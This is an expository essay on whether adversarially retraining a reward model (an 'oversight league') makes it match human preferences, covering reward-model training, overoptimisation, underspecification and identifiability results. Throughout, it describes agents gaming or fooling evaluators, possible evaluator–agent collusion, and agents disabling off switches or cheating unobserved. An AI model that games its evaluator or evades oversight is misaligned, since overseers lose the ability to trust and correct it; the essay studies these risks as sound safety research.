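# Whether adversarial training leads an evaluator to human preferences

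## The training scheme and the objection to it

An evaluator is a model that scores an AI agent's behaviour in place of a human judge. The agent may be a chatbot, a game-playing program or a system that operates a computer. Developers first train the evaluator on people's judgements, then train the agent to score well with it. Because the evaluator only approximates what people want, this training tends to produce behaviour that scores well but that people would dislike. One proposed remedy is to repeatedly retrain the evaluator on the outputs it wrongly scored highly. It is an open question whether this produces an evaluator that matches human preferences or only one that the agent can no longer exploit.

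The agent can "fool" the evaluator without intending to deceive it. Training makes whatever scores well more frequent, so if the evaluator overrates long answers, the answers get longer.

### Why developers train evaluators

Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought high rewards. In a computer game, the score can serve as the reward, but a task like answering an email has no score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learning the reward from people. A user gives feedback on samples of the agent's behaviour, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict that feedback and supplies the agent's rewards.

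Asking a person for every reward would be impractical because reinforcement learning needs so many trials. Leike and colleagues mention weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game. A reward model can provide rewards immediately, as often as training needs them. The user also doesn't need to know how to do the task. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They allow exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can take as much knowledge as giving it, though an explanation makes checking easier. Developers can later use a more capable agent in the same set-up, but that agent will also be better at finding the evaluator's mistakes.

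The obvious alternative is to write the evaluator by hand, but this has a poor record. Leike and colleagues cite BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation quality, as one example of a measure that produces degenerate results when a system optimises it directly.

Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward function exists. If at least one possible history of behaviour avoids the known failures, such as an agent disabling its off switch or cheating when nobody is watching, then some reward function gives its highest reward only to histories that avoid them. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will therefore avoid those failures. The argument is sound, but it doesn't help anyone find the function. For that, Leike and colleagues rely on having the right data and on a reward model that generalises correctly from them. The dispute over adversarial training is mostly about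 whether the reward model will generalise correctly.

The intended evaluator is the one that agrees with what people prefer, on new cases as well as old ones. People disagree, but Leike and colleagues set that problem aside by considering a single agent and a single user.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

For language models, the usual evaluator is a reward model that has learned from comparisons. Marks out of ten are unreliable, since one person's seven is another person's five, so developers show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The reward model is a neural network that takes a question x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Nobody tells the network what the number should be. Training relies instead on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from pairwise contests. It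 turns the gap between two scores into a probability that answer a beats answer b:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the two answers have equal scores, the model gives the chosen one a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is two points ahead, its chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over a large set of comparisons. This raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected answers, most strongly where the model has the order wrong.

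The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons can teach the model which of two answers is better but not whether either is good enough. An evaluator that must accept or reject single outputs needs training answers labelled "good" or "bad". Nearly the same formula works for those labels, with σ(r(x, y)) as the probability that the answer is good. The loss also covers only the answers in the data, so the score for an answer unlike any that people judged depends on how the network happens to generalise.

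The agent's training is then, in effect, a search for outputs with high scores. Some of these outputs are good, and some are false acceptances, which are bad outputs that the evaluator scores as good. In a false rejection, the evaluator scores a good output as bad. This error is harder to notice, and may never be found, because the agent learns to produce fewer outputs of that kind. When the search goes far enough, the evaluator's score can keep rising while true quality falls, a stage researchers call overoptimisation.

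Detecting it requires some measure of true quality, and people are again too slow and too expensive to judge every output at every stage. Experimenters instead use a gold evaluator, a model, often a large one, whose scores they treat as the true preferences. The gold evaluator labels the training examples, a second evaluator learns from those labels, and the agent trains against the second evaluator. The experimenters track both evaluators' scores during training, and where the scores diverge, they can measure the error exactly. This setup is somewhat unrealistic, because the gold evaluator is itself a neural network, often closely related to the model that learns from it, and its preferences may well be easier to learn than people's.

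### Oversight leagues

The idea that an evaluator should adapt as the agent improves is old by the field's standards. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested making the reward function itself an agent that would look for situations that the trained system rated highly and a person would rate poorly. They added that this checking agent would have to be more powerful, in some subtle sense, than the agent it checked. They discussed the idea in one paragraph and did not specify a procedure.

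In September 2022, Paul Bricman described a fuller procedure, the oversight league, in *Hypothesis Subspace*, a series of proposals written at a research incubator hosted by the company Conjecture. The name comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which improved by playing against a league of opponents that included specialists in exploiting its weaknesses. Bricman offered the oversight league as an idea to explore, without experiments.

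The case for the scheme rests on five assumptions. People will not manage to write down an exact formula for human values before very powerful AI arrives, so an imperfect evaluator is the best they can hope for ("AGI Hard, Human Values Harder"). A capable enough agent can game any fixed evaluator, and will eventually game one that improves more slowly than it does ("Linear Capability Ordering"). Human judges cannot improve without limit, so an agent would eventually game them too ("Humans Are Not True Gamers"). The evaluator therefore has to be a machine that improves at least as fast as the agent. An agent that is only slightly behind the evaluator can still learn from the contest ("Zone of Proximal Development"). But if the agent gets ahead, even by a little, the result is catastrophic, because it can then stay ahead unnoticed ("Point of No Return").

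Suppose developers want an agent that rewrites hospital letters in plain language for patients. People supply a fixed set of good rewrites. The developers train an evaluator to tell these from the agent's clumsy early attempts, then train the agent against the evaluator. Perhaps the evaluator has learned that good letters are short and warm, so the agent starts to write short, warm letters that leave out the diagnosis. The developers add those letters to the bad examples and retrain the evaluator, and letters without a diagnosis no longer score well. The agent's next letters all include a diagnosis, but it is sometimes wrong.

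The bad examples therefore grow in number and become subtler as the agent improves. The scheme has no overseer, that is, no person or procedure that judges and labels the examples as they come in. A letter counts as bad because the agent wrote it.

Bricman proposed training each player against both the current version of its opponent and a mixture of past versions. Training against the current version exposes current weaknesses. Training against past versions guards against forgetting, so that the evaluator does not get worse at catching missing diagnoses while it learns to catch wrong ones. The evaluator alone would also train against future opponents. For this, the developers would simulate several further updates of both players, work out how a given change to the evaluator would fare once the agent had adapted to it, and use the result in the present update. The aim is to avoid repairs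 that the agent could get around a step or two later. Bricman acknowledged that simulating a more advanced agent than the current one is risky, and proposed running the simulation in isolation. Bricman also thought this part of the league was a promising place to look for formal guarantees of safety, based on ideas from game theory.

Two more training signals go only to the evaluator, to keep it ahead. One is standard adversarial training, familiar from image recognition, where changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can change a classifier's label. Developers alter an example within tight limits to cause the largest possible error, then train the evaluator on the altered version. For some variants, mathematicians can prove a bound on the worst error within those limits.

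The other signal, contrastive dreaming, was new as far as Bricman knew. It removes the tight limits. The developers start from some input and change it freely, in any way that raises the evaluator's score, until the evaluator rates the result as superb. They then use that result as a bad example. The method is modeled on DeepDream, a technique that exaggerates whatever an image classifier takes for a dog until the picture no longer resembles any real one. The distortion is easy to see in an image, but labeling the highest-scoring hospital letter "bad" presumes that the letter is distorted too and not simply excellent.

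The evaluator learns most from bad outputs that it wrongly accepted, and almost nothing from those it already rejects with confidence. The league therefore needs the agent to win individual exchanges, but under the "Point of No Return" assumption, even a small overall lead for the agent would make the scheme fail. Contrastive dreaming eases this tension because it produces false acceptances without any help from the agent. Nobody knows how large a lead the evaluator would keep in practice.

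Bricman also asked whether the two players might collude, with the evaluator inflating the agent's grades. The answer was that the game is zero-sum, because the evaluator's training rewards accurate estimates of what people find desirable, and inflated grades would make those estimates worse. This is a fair reply on collusion, but it assumes that the evaluator's training target is the same as what people find desirable, and that is the assumption that most needs an argument.

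The assumptions do not connect the race between the two players to human values. They measure an evaluator's capability by how well it resists gaming, and an evaluator that accepted only the original good letters would resist gaming very well but be useless. To make the connection, Bricman offered little more than the stated aim that the evaluator should approach an exact specification of human values "in the limit" of the two players' joint improvement.

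### The exchange under the proposal

In the short thread under the proposal, one commenter objected to the assumption that evaluators and agents can be ranked on a single scale of capability. The commenter's counterexample was a very weak evaluator whose only rule is to reject anything from an agent with one specific source code. Almost every other agent can game this evaluator, but that agent cannot, even if it can game a very strong evaluator. Bricman conceded that this was probably the most fragile of the five assumptions, but wondered whether a league would ever produce such an evaluator. The example is contrived, but the same problem can arise in ordinary cases. An evaluator can be well ahead of the agent on missing diagnoses and behind it on wrong doses, and then "ahead" has no single meaning.

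The same commenter asked whether such schemes only turn the problem of aligning one system into the problem of aligning a system made of two parts. Bricman answered that developers first align the agent with the evaluator, which they know how to do because the evaluator runs on a computer. They then try to align the evaluator with people's true objective, using the fixed good examples and the growing stock of bad ones. Even if developers can do the first step, the scheme works only if the second also succeeds.

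Another question in the thread was about that second half, namely how the property that the evaluator selects for connects to what people want. The commenter called such properties "legible", meaning easy to measure. What makes a person press a Like button is legible, but the person's preferences often are not. An AI system that infers preferences does so through a model of people in which the preferences are hidden quantities. That model has to mostly fit our own opinions about what our preferences are and what counts as reasoning well about them. The commenter also asked how the evaluator would learn about people. Bricman admitted that it would not interact with them at all and that this was a shortcoming in most ways. A possible fix was to let the system go back to people for more good examples, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine learns a person's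 goals by working with that person.

Bricman then argued in the scheme's favour that the agent can supply an unlimited number of examples of what people do not want, and that the evaluator can learn from all of them. Bricman also included an objection from someone identified only as "Adam". Adam worried that "there might be many different 'limits' of the oversight process", all of them coherent with the initial examples. It was also not clear to Adam that Bricman had any argument that the process would "pick one that we actually want".

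In the hospital case, suppose one evaluator accepts letters that inform the patient and another accepts letters that reassure the patient. The original good letters do both, and the agent's bad letters have so far done neither, so each is a fitting evaluator, meaning that it agrees with every labelled example to date. But the first would reject a letter that plays down a grave result, while the second would accept it. Until someone labels such a letter, the examples give no basis for choosing between the two evaluators. This is called underdetermination: several fitting evaluators disagree on unlabelled cases.

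An unlimited supply of bad examples does not answer the objection by itself, because it may still omit the letter that separates the rivals. The agent has to come upon that letter in its search for a high score, and the letter then has to receive the right label. Bricman did not claim to know whether agent pressure, the effect on the evaluator of retraining on the outputs that fooled it, would force it "all the way to accurate human preferences". The only evidence offered was an analogy with generative adversarial networks, pairs of models in which one produces imitations and the other learns to spot them, and Bricman considered their record mixed. Later that month, in *(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers*, Bricman (2022) suggested testing this by rerunning a league from resampled good examples and seeing how much the resulting evaluators differ.

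### Three outcomes

In each round, the agent finds outputs that the current evaluator accepts, and the developers add new labelled examples to the old ones and retrain the evaluator on them all. Adam's "limit" can be described more exactly as an end point of this process, meaning an evaluator that further rounds no longer change.

The process may never reach a stable point. The agent may keep finding new tricks for as long as training continues, or the players may cycle, so that the agent goes back to leaving out diagnoses each time the evaluator has learned to concentrate on wrong ones. Bricman's training against past opponents should help with cycling, but it does nothing about an endless supply of new tricks.

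The evaluator may instead settle on an end point that nobody intended. It would then keep accepting letters that are reassuring but misleading, either because the agent never wrote one in training or because whoever labelled the letters found them reassuring too. The remaining possibility is the intended one, in which the evaluator settles and its judgments match people's on letters that are new to both it and the agent.

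An intended end point and an unintended one look the same from within the training run, because in both cases the agent's outputs stop changing the evaluator. Telling them apart requires an outside judgement, either from people who look at new cases or, in an experiment, from a gold evaluator. Even if the evaluator has stopped changing, it may not have reached an end point, since a stronger agent could start changing it again.

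## Why the same examples fit many evaluators

Suppose answers to a question differ only in whether they are correct, cite a source, and read as polished. That gives eight kinds of answer. An evaluator accepts or rejects each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible evaluators.

People have labelled three of the eight kinds of answer. They accept correct, sourced answers, whether polished or not, and reject answers that are incorrect, unsourced and unpolished. An evaluator that agrees with these labels can accept or reject each of the other five kinds, so 2⁵ = 32 evaluators fit the labels.

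| Kind of answer | People's label | "Accept if correct" | "Accept if sourced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, sourced, polished | accept | accept | accept |
| correct, sourced | accept | accept | accept |
| correct, polished | none | accept | reject |
| sourced, polished | none | reject | accept |
| correct only | none | accept | reject |
| sourced only | none | reject | accept |
| polished only | none | reject | reject |
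| none of the three | reject | reject | reject |

The two evaluators agree on all three kinds that people labelled but disagree on four of the five unlabelled kinds. If people want correct answers, "accept if correct" is the intended evaluator, but it fits the three labels no better than the other evaluator does.

The labels cut the 256 evaluators to 32. They ruled out "accept if polished", because people accepted an unpolished answer. But "accept if correct and sourced" and "accept anything with at least one of the three qualities" also fit the labels. On each unlabelled kind of answer, 16 of the 32 evaluators accept and 16 reject, so a vote among them would tie. If a learner expects a correct but unsourced answer to be good, that expectation comes from the learner rather than the labels.

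A million more labels on the same three kinds of answer would still leave 32 evaluators that fit. Only a label on a new kind reduces that number, so it matters which kinds the agent produces. Real answers also differ in many more than three ways, and 20 yes-or-no features give more than a million kinds.

Comparisons between answers have the same limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes a pair in which the chosen answer is more cautious and mentions uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and omits a critical caveat. A reward model could learn from this pair to favour caution, length, or that particular caveat. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn about format or refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness. An oversight league starts in roughly this position because its first bad examples are an agent's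 clumsy early attempts.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

In the eight-answer example, labelling every kind would end the uncertainty. For agents that act over many steps, some uncertainty can remain even with unlimited feedback. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In their setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and a reward function gives a number for each step. A discount factor γ per step makes later rewards count for less. If two reward functions would produce the same feedback, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them, and the reward function is "partially identifiable".

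The best-known case is potential shaping. Suppose an assistant can either write an answer at once or look up sources first. Evaluator A rewards the finished answer, while evaluator B rewards the research.

| Step | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Look up sources | 0 | 9 |
| Write the answer, with sources in hand | 10 | 0 |
| Write the answer at once | 5 | 5 |

With γ = 0.9, the route through the sources is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 to evaluator A and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 to evaluator B. Writing at once is worth 5 to both. Someone who compares only complete routes will therefore never find out which evaluator they are training. In general, one can pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for final states, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

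new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains a reward of Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Here Φ is 10 when the agent has the sources and 0 otherwise. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such changes never alter which behaviour is best, so an agent that maximises A's reward and one that maximises B's will both look up the sources.

Skalse and colleagues proved which changes to the reward function each common kind of feedback would fail to reveal. Some of their results follow, all for unlimited feedback in a fixed environment.

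| Feedback | Changes that make no difference to it |
|---|---|
| Everything a perfect expert would do | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Everything an imperfect expert would do, if costly mistakes are rarer | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ for all starting states, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |
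| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Any change to impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of runs | Any change to impossible steps, multiplying all rewards by a positive number and, in some environments, other changes that keep the rewards in order |

This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same result in the developers' intended use. If they only want the best behaviour in the environment where they collected the feedback, most of the ambiguity in the table is harmless.

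Error-free comparisons are an exception. Suppose people rank three hospital letters, with a misleading letter at the bottom, a plain one in the middle and an excellent one at the top. Scores of 0, 9 and 10 fit this ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 10. An agent must choose between a safe method that always yields the plain letter and a risky one that yields the excellent or the misleading letter with equal chance. The risky method scores 5 on average under both sets, so the first set favours the safe method and the second favours the risky one. Judges who sometimes make mistakes are more informative here, because they mix up two letters more often when the letters are close in value, and the error rate shows the size of the gap. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues say that such assumptions are generally unlikely to hold exactly.

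Ambiguity also becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose that during training a search returns a current source half the time and an outdated one half the time. An expert's behaviour depends only on the average value of searching. If that average is 5, current and outdated sources may be worth 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or 0 and 10. If a new search tool then returns only current sources, searching is worth 5, 10 or 0, depending on which reward function the learner picked. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any choice of values, some reward function fits all of the expert's behaviour in the old environment and assigns exactly those values to every action whose consequences have changed. The proof requires a reward function that can depend on the outcome of a step as well as on the action.

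Comparing parts of runs avoids this problem, since people can judge the two outcomes separately. But these comparisons still don't determine the rewards for steps that were impossible during training. If the new environment consists largely of states the agent couldn't reach in the old one, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learner's own tendencies. A more capable agent creates the same difficulty in practice, because it gets into situations that earlier agents never reached and nobody judged.

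Feedback from several environments can help narrow down which evaluators fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a comparison of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, cites a 2021 proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. But such proofs need a known rule for how preferences lead to behaviour, and no such rule is known for people.

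### Preferences and mistakes

Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may hate getting wet or may wrongly expect rain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that, in general, behaviour does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future without further restrictions. An observer can infer the beliefs if the reward is already known, say 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, but with human values the reward is unknown.

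Researchers usually deal with this ambiguity by assuming a model of behaviour, for instance that people choose the best action apart from random errors. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions. A companion analysis, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), extends the theory to hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay matters most when the reward is near. Hyperbolic discounting is thought to describe people better, but their goals remain ambiguous even with infinite data.

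Armstrong and Mindermann considered an observer who assumes no model and relies on simplicity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, written π, and has to recover p and R. A pair fits if p(R) = π.

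Without a preference for simplicity, behaviour can't identify a reward function. For any behaviour π and any reward function R, a planner that ignores R and always outputs π fits the behaviour. An assistant that acts on a reward function chosen this way has no good guarantee either, because whatever it does, its shortfall under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then describe three absurd pairs that fit any behaviour:

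- The person wants nothing and simply acts this way.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and succeeds every time.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action available.

All three absurd pairs are about as simple as any fitting pair can be. Running a fitting pair's planner on its reward generates the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each absurd pair adds only a line or two to that program, so it is close to the minimum length.

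A fourth construction is more troubling because it starts from the sensible pair of planner and reward. It reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back. The behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer, but someone who wants to be healthy and makes some mistakes is now described as someone who wants to be ill and pursues that goal very badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a less artificial example of opposite goals behind one action. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely hand could beat hers. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence to mean that he will. An observer who could see how she decides might be able to tell which goal she has, provided they knew which parts of her thinking were about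 the cards and which were about Bob.

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity leads to the wrong pair also requires the sensible pair to be more complicated than the absurd ones. They point out that the sensible pair has to specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that long efforts to find a simple theory of human rationality have failed. But they have no proof and call this part a conjecture. It is the weakest part of the argument, because human behaviour itself needs a very long program, so a long description of the sensible pair does little to show that the absurd pairs are simpler. If the brain contains something like goals and planning, describing those two parts might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour.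 The proof about the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, but it shows only that this pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

An evaluator learns from people's judgements rather than from everything they do, but judgements are also a kind of behaviour. Suppose people accept a wrong answer that is well written and cites sources. Either they don't mind the error or they didn't notice it. Both cases produce the same label, but they call for different evaluators.

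### How far modest assumptions go

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" they did not get from observation alone, and that a machine would need some of these too. They present the theorem as a reason to look for a minimal set.

In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considered how many such assumptions might be enough. On the optimistic view, a few labelled statements would do, such as "people are at least weakly rational" or a worked example of one bias. Once the machine had a rough idea of what a preference is, it could make sense of psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, and learn the rest from them. Without that idea, it could predict every word of those texts but still treat them as behaviour to explain rather than information to believe,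 as one might treat a dishonest politician's speech.

On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong notes that the effect of an irrelevant number on a price looks formally much like a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias resemble neither that effect nor each other. The moral preference for purity seems to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Developers could correct the evaluator's mistakes one by one, but each correction would help only a little, and the evaluator would go wrong again wherever labels were missing. Greater intelligence would not help, because the evaluator would still lack information about where people draw the line between preference and bias.

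The pessimistic case closely resembles adversarial training gone wrong. Armstrong does not say which case is more likely. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect one more than the other. This comparison could reduce the number of assumptions, and reward models already learn from approval. However, biases that affect both equally would remain.

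Bricman compared the problem to enlarging a blurred image. Many sharp images shrink to the same blurred one, so the software has to choose among them without enough information to identify the right one. Bricman's partial answer was that language models have absorbed a lot of implicit knowledge about people, so their choice should be better than an arbitrary one, even if they are unlikely to recover the exact original. This is plausible, and it suggests a test, which is to give the same examples to several learners and see whether they fill in the missing detail in the same way.

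### Equal accuracy and different judgements

Real models rarely agree with every training example, so experimenters study models with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data. A training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on new data like the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called such a procedure underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which gave the problem its usual name.

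The simplest illustration is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. Yet in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. More early case counts would not help much, so epidemiologists use outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

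The same happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and other chance elements of training. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the photographs were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two classifiers typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Some of the 51% reflects low accuracy, because the classifiers got only about 26% of ObjectNet right and two models can be wrong in different ways. Far more prior training, in a larger classifier, reduced the disagreement considerably but did not eliminate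 it. Versions of that classifier reached 86.2% on ImageNet and disagreed on 6% of its photographs and 25% of ObjectNet's.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the corresponding experiment on reward models. At each of three sizes, they trained from scratch five language models that differed only in random seed, then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising online posts, answering helpfully and summarising news accurately. On familiar data, the 25 matched people's choices at almost the same rate. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, chose the same summary of an online post as people did in 71.4% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

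The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they came from the same original language model, and 40% of the time if they did not. Random picks would match 6% of the time. Training on the same data therefore raised agreement well above chance, but reward models with different starting points still usually disagreed about which summary was best.

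Disagreement about the best of 16 may not matter if several are nearly as good, so the scores are more informative. When a reward model picked one of 64 summaries, it gave its pick an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models from other starting points gave the same picks an average of 2.35. Judging by their scores, about three quarters of the improvement was real and the rest came from quirks of the model that did the picking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of its summaries agreed less and less, especially when the agent was allowed to move far from its original behaviour.

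If evaluators that fit the same examples make different mistakes, averaging them should help. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by combining the scores of five reward models into an ensemble. They used a larger reward model as the gold evaluator, and added a separate language model as a judge because the larger model had learned from the same preference data and might share some errors. In best-of-64 selection, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one starting point, and 90.0% for an ensemble whose members had five different starting points.

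The gains were larger where single models failed badly. With the smallest reward models on the helpfulness task, the gold evaluator's score was 1.43 while a strong penalty kept the agent close to its original behaviour. When the researchers relaxed the penalty, the score fell to −0.35. With an ensemble from five starting points, the score under the same relaxed penalty was 1.22, still below that ensemble's best of 1.75.

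Some failures got past every ensemble because all the members made the same mistake. Lists rose to about half of all answers from agents trained for helpfulness, although they made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. When agents were trained for accuracy, their news summaries became short and dropped numbers, since a summary with few claims is seldom wrong. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these shared errors from underspecification. In one of their examples, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Training on those pictures would favor the same shortcut in any model, whatever its random seed. Agreement among evaluators that fit the same examples is therefore weak evidence that they are right, particularly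 on outputs unlike anything in the training data.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) later confirmed this spread by training ten reward models with identical settings on identical data. The models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of this spread may be harmless, since training on comparisons does not fix the overall level of a model's scores. Banerjee and colleagues propose making the agent more cautious where the models' scores vary most. In a simulated choice among three options, this cut the chance of doing worse than random choice from 39% to 0.15%. But the simulation assumes that the errors are independent and average out to zero, which is untrue of errors like the preference for lists.

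The language model from which a reward model starts also affects its values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as the reply. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". Across all ten models, on 27 positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negative questions, such as what the worst thing ever is, which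 fits the same difference in values. The effect was medium-sized.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before any training on preferences. They then trained their own reward models from both, using the same data and settings, and the difference persisted across different sources and amounts of data. One-word replies to sweeping questions are very different from the answers that people usually compare, so one would expect the preference data to have the least influence on them. Such replies are also fairly close to what people mean by values.

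An evaluator's starting point also affects how it judges ordinary text. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, compares reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu. Each group ranked text from its own base model slightly higher than the other groups did, and the effect held when the researchers separated the models by training data. An evaluator built from the same language model as the agent will probably begin with a slight preference for the agent's writing.

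## What the agent's counterexamples can rule out

Many evaluators can fit a fixed set of examples, but an oversight league keeps adding examples. When the agent produces a bad output that the evaluator accepts, that output is a counterexample, because it shows that the current evaluator is wrong. Labeling the output as bad rules out every evaluator that would have accepted it. Since the 1960s, learning theorists have studied how much a learner can determine from such corrections, mostly for machines that learn a language from sentences. Their results assume correct labels, as does the argument here; wrong labels cause further problems.

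### Learning from good examples alone

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold described learning as a process with no fixed end. His theory treats a language as a set of strings, so it can also apply to the set of outputs that people would accept. The learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is correct. It receives examples one at a time and names a candidate after each. It identifies the correct set "in the limit" if, after finitely many examples, it names that set and never changes its answer. It has to succeed whichever candidate is correct and in whatever order the examples come. It doesn't have to know that it has finished, and usually it can't know.

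Gold showed that good examples alone are often not enough. Suppose only the length of a hospital letter matters, and the candidate rules are "up to 1 page", "up to 2 pages" and so on for every number, plus "any length". An opponent shows the learner one-page letters until it names "up to 1 page", then mixes in two-page letters until it names "up to 2 pages", and so on. The learner has to name each limit eventually, because the examples would look the same if that limit were the right answer. It therefore keeps changing its answer and never settles on "any length", which is the right answer because the full sequence contains letters of every length. A learner that says "any length" from the start avoids this problem, but if there is a limit, good letters alone will never reveal it.

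Gold proved the same for any list that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set, and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) restates the result. If all the candidates are finite, good examples are enough.

Examples of bad letters remove the difficulty. The learner can guess that any length is allowed until it sees a letter labeled too long, and then guess the highest limit consistent with the labels. Further bad letters can lower that guess, but never below the true limit. If every length eventually appears with its label, the learner ends with the right limit.

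*Identification of Probabilities* (2017) argues that a learner can do without bad examples under fairly mild assumptions about chance. It gives the example of a child who thinks "dog" means any animal. Seeing more dogs will never correct this mistake, but if examples arrive at random, then, roughly, what never arrives is probably not in the set. However, an evaluator's good examples are rarely a random sample. In the eight-answer example, both kinds of answer that people had accepted cited a source. A learner that took them for a random sample of good answers would wrongly conclude that unsourced answers are bad.

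*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's model to something close to a modern evaluator. The detector has to decide whether a language model ever produces a false statement (a hallucination). It sees true statements one by one and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. The candidates are possible "worlds", each with its own set of true statements. Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists exactly when a learner could identify the right world from true statements alone, which is impossible for most lists of worlds.

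Half of the proof is easy, because someone who has identified the true statements can check the language model's output against them, item by item. For the other half, someone with a working detector can go through the candidate worlds in order, drop any that lacks a true statement already seen, and run the detector on each of the rest as if that world were a language model. The detector would flag any world that is too broad, since such a world contains false statements, and true statements alone can't show that a world is too broad.

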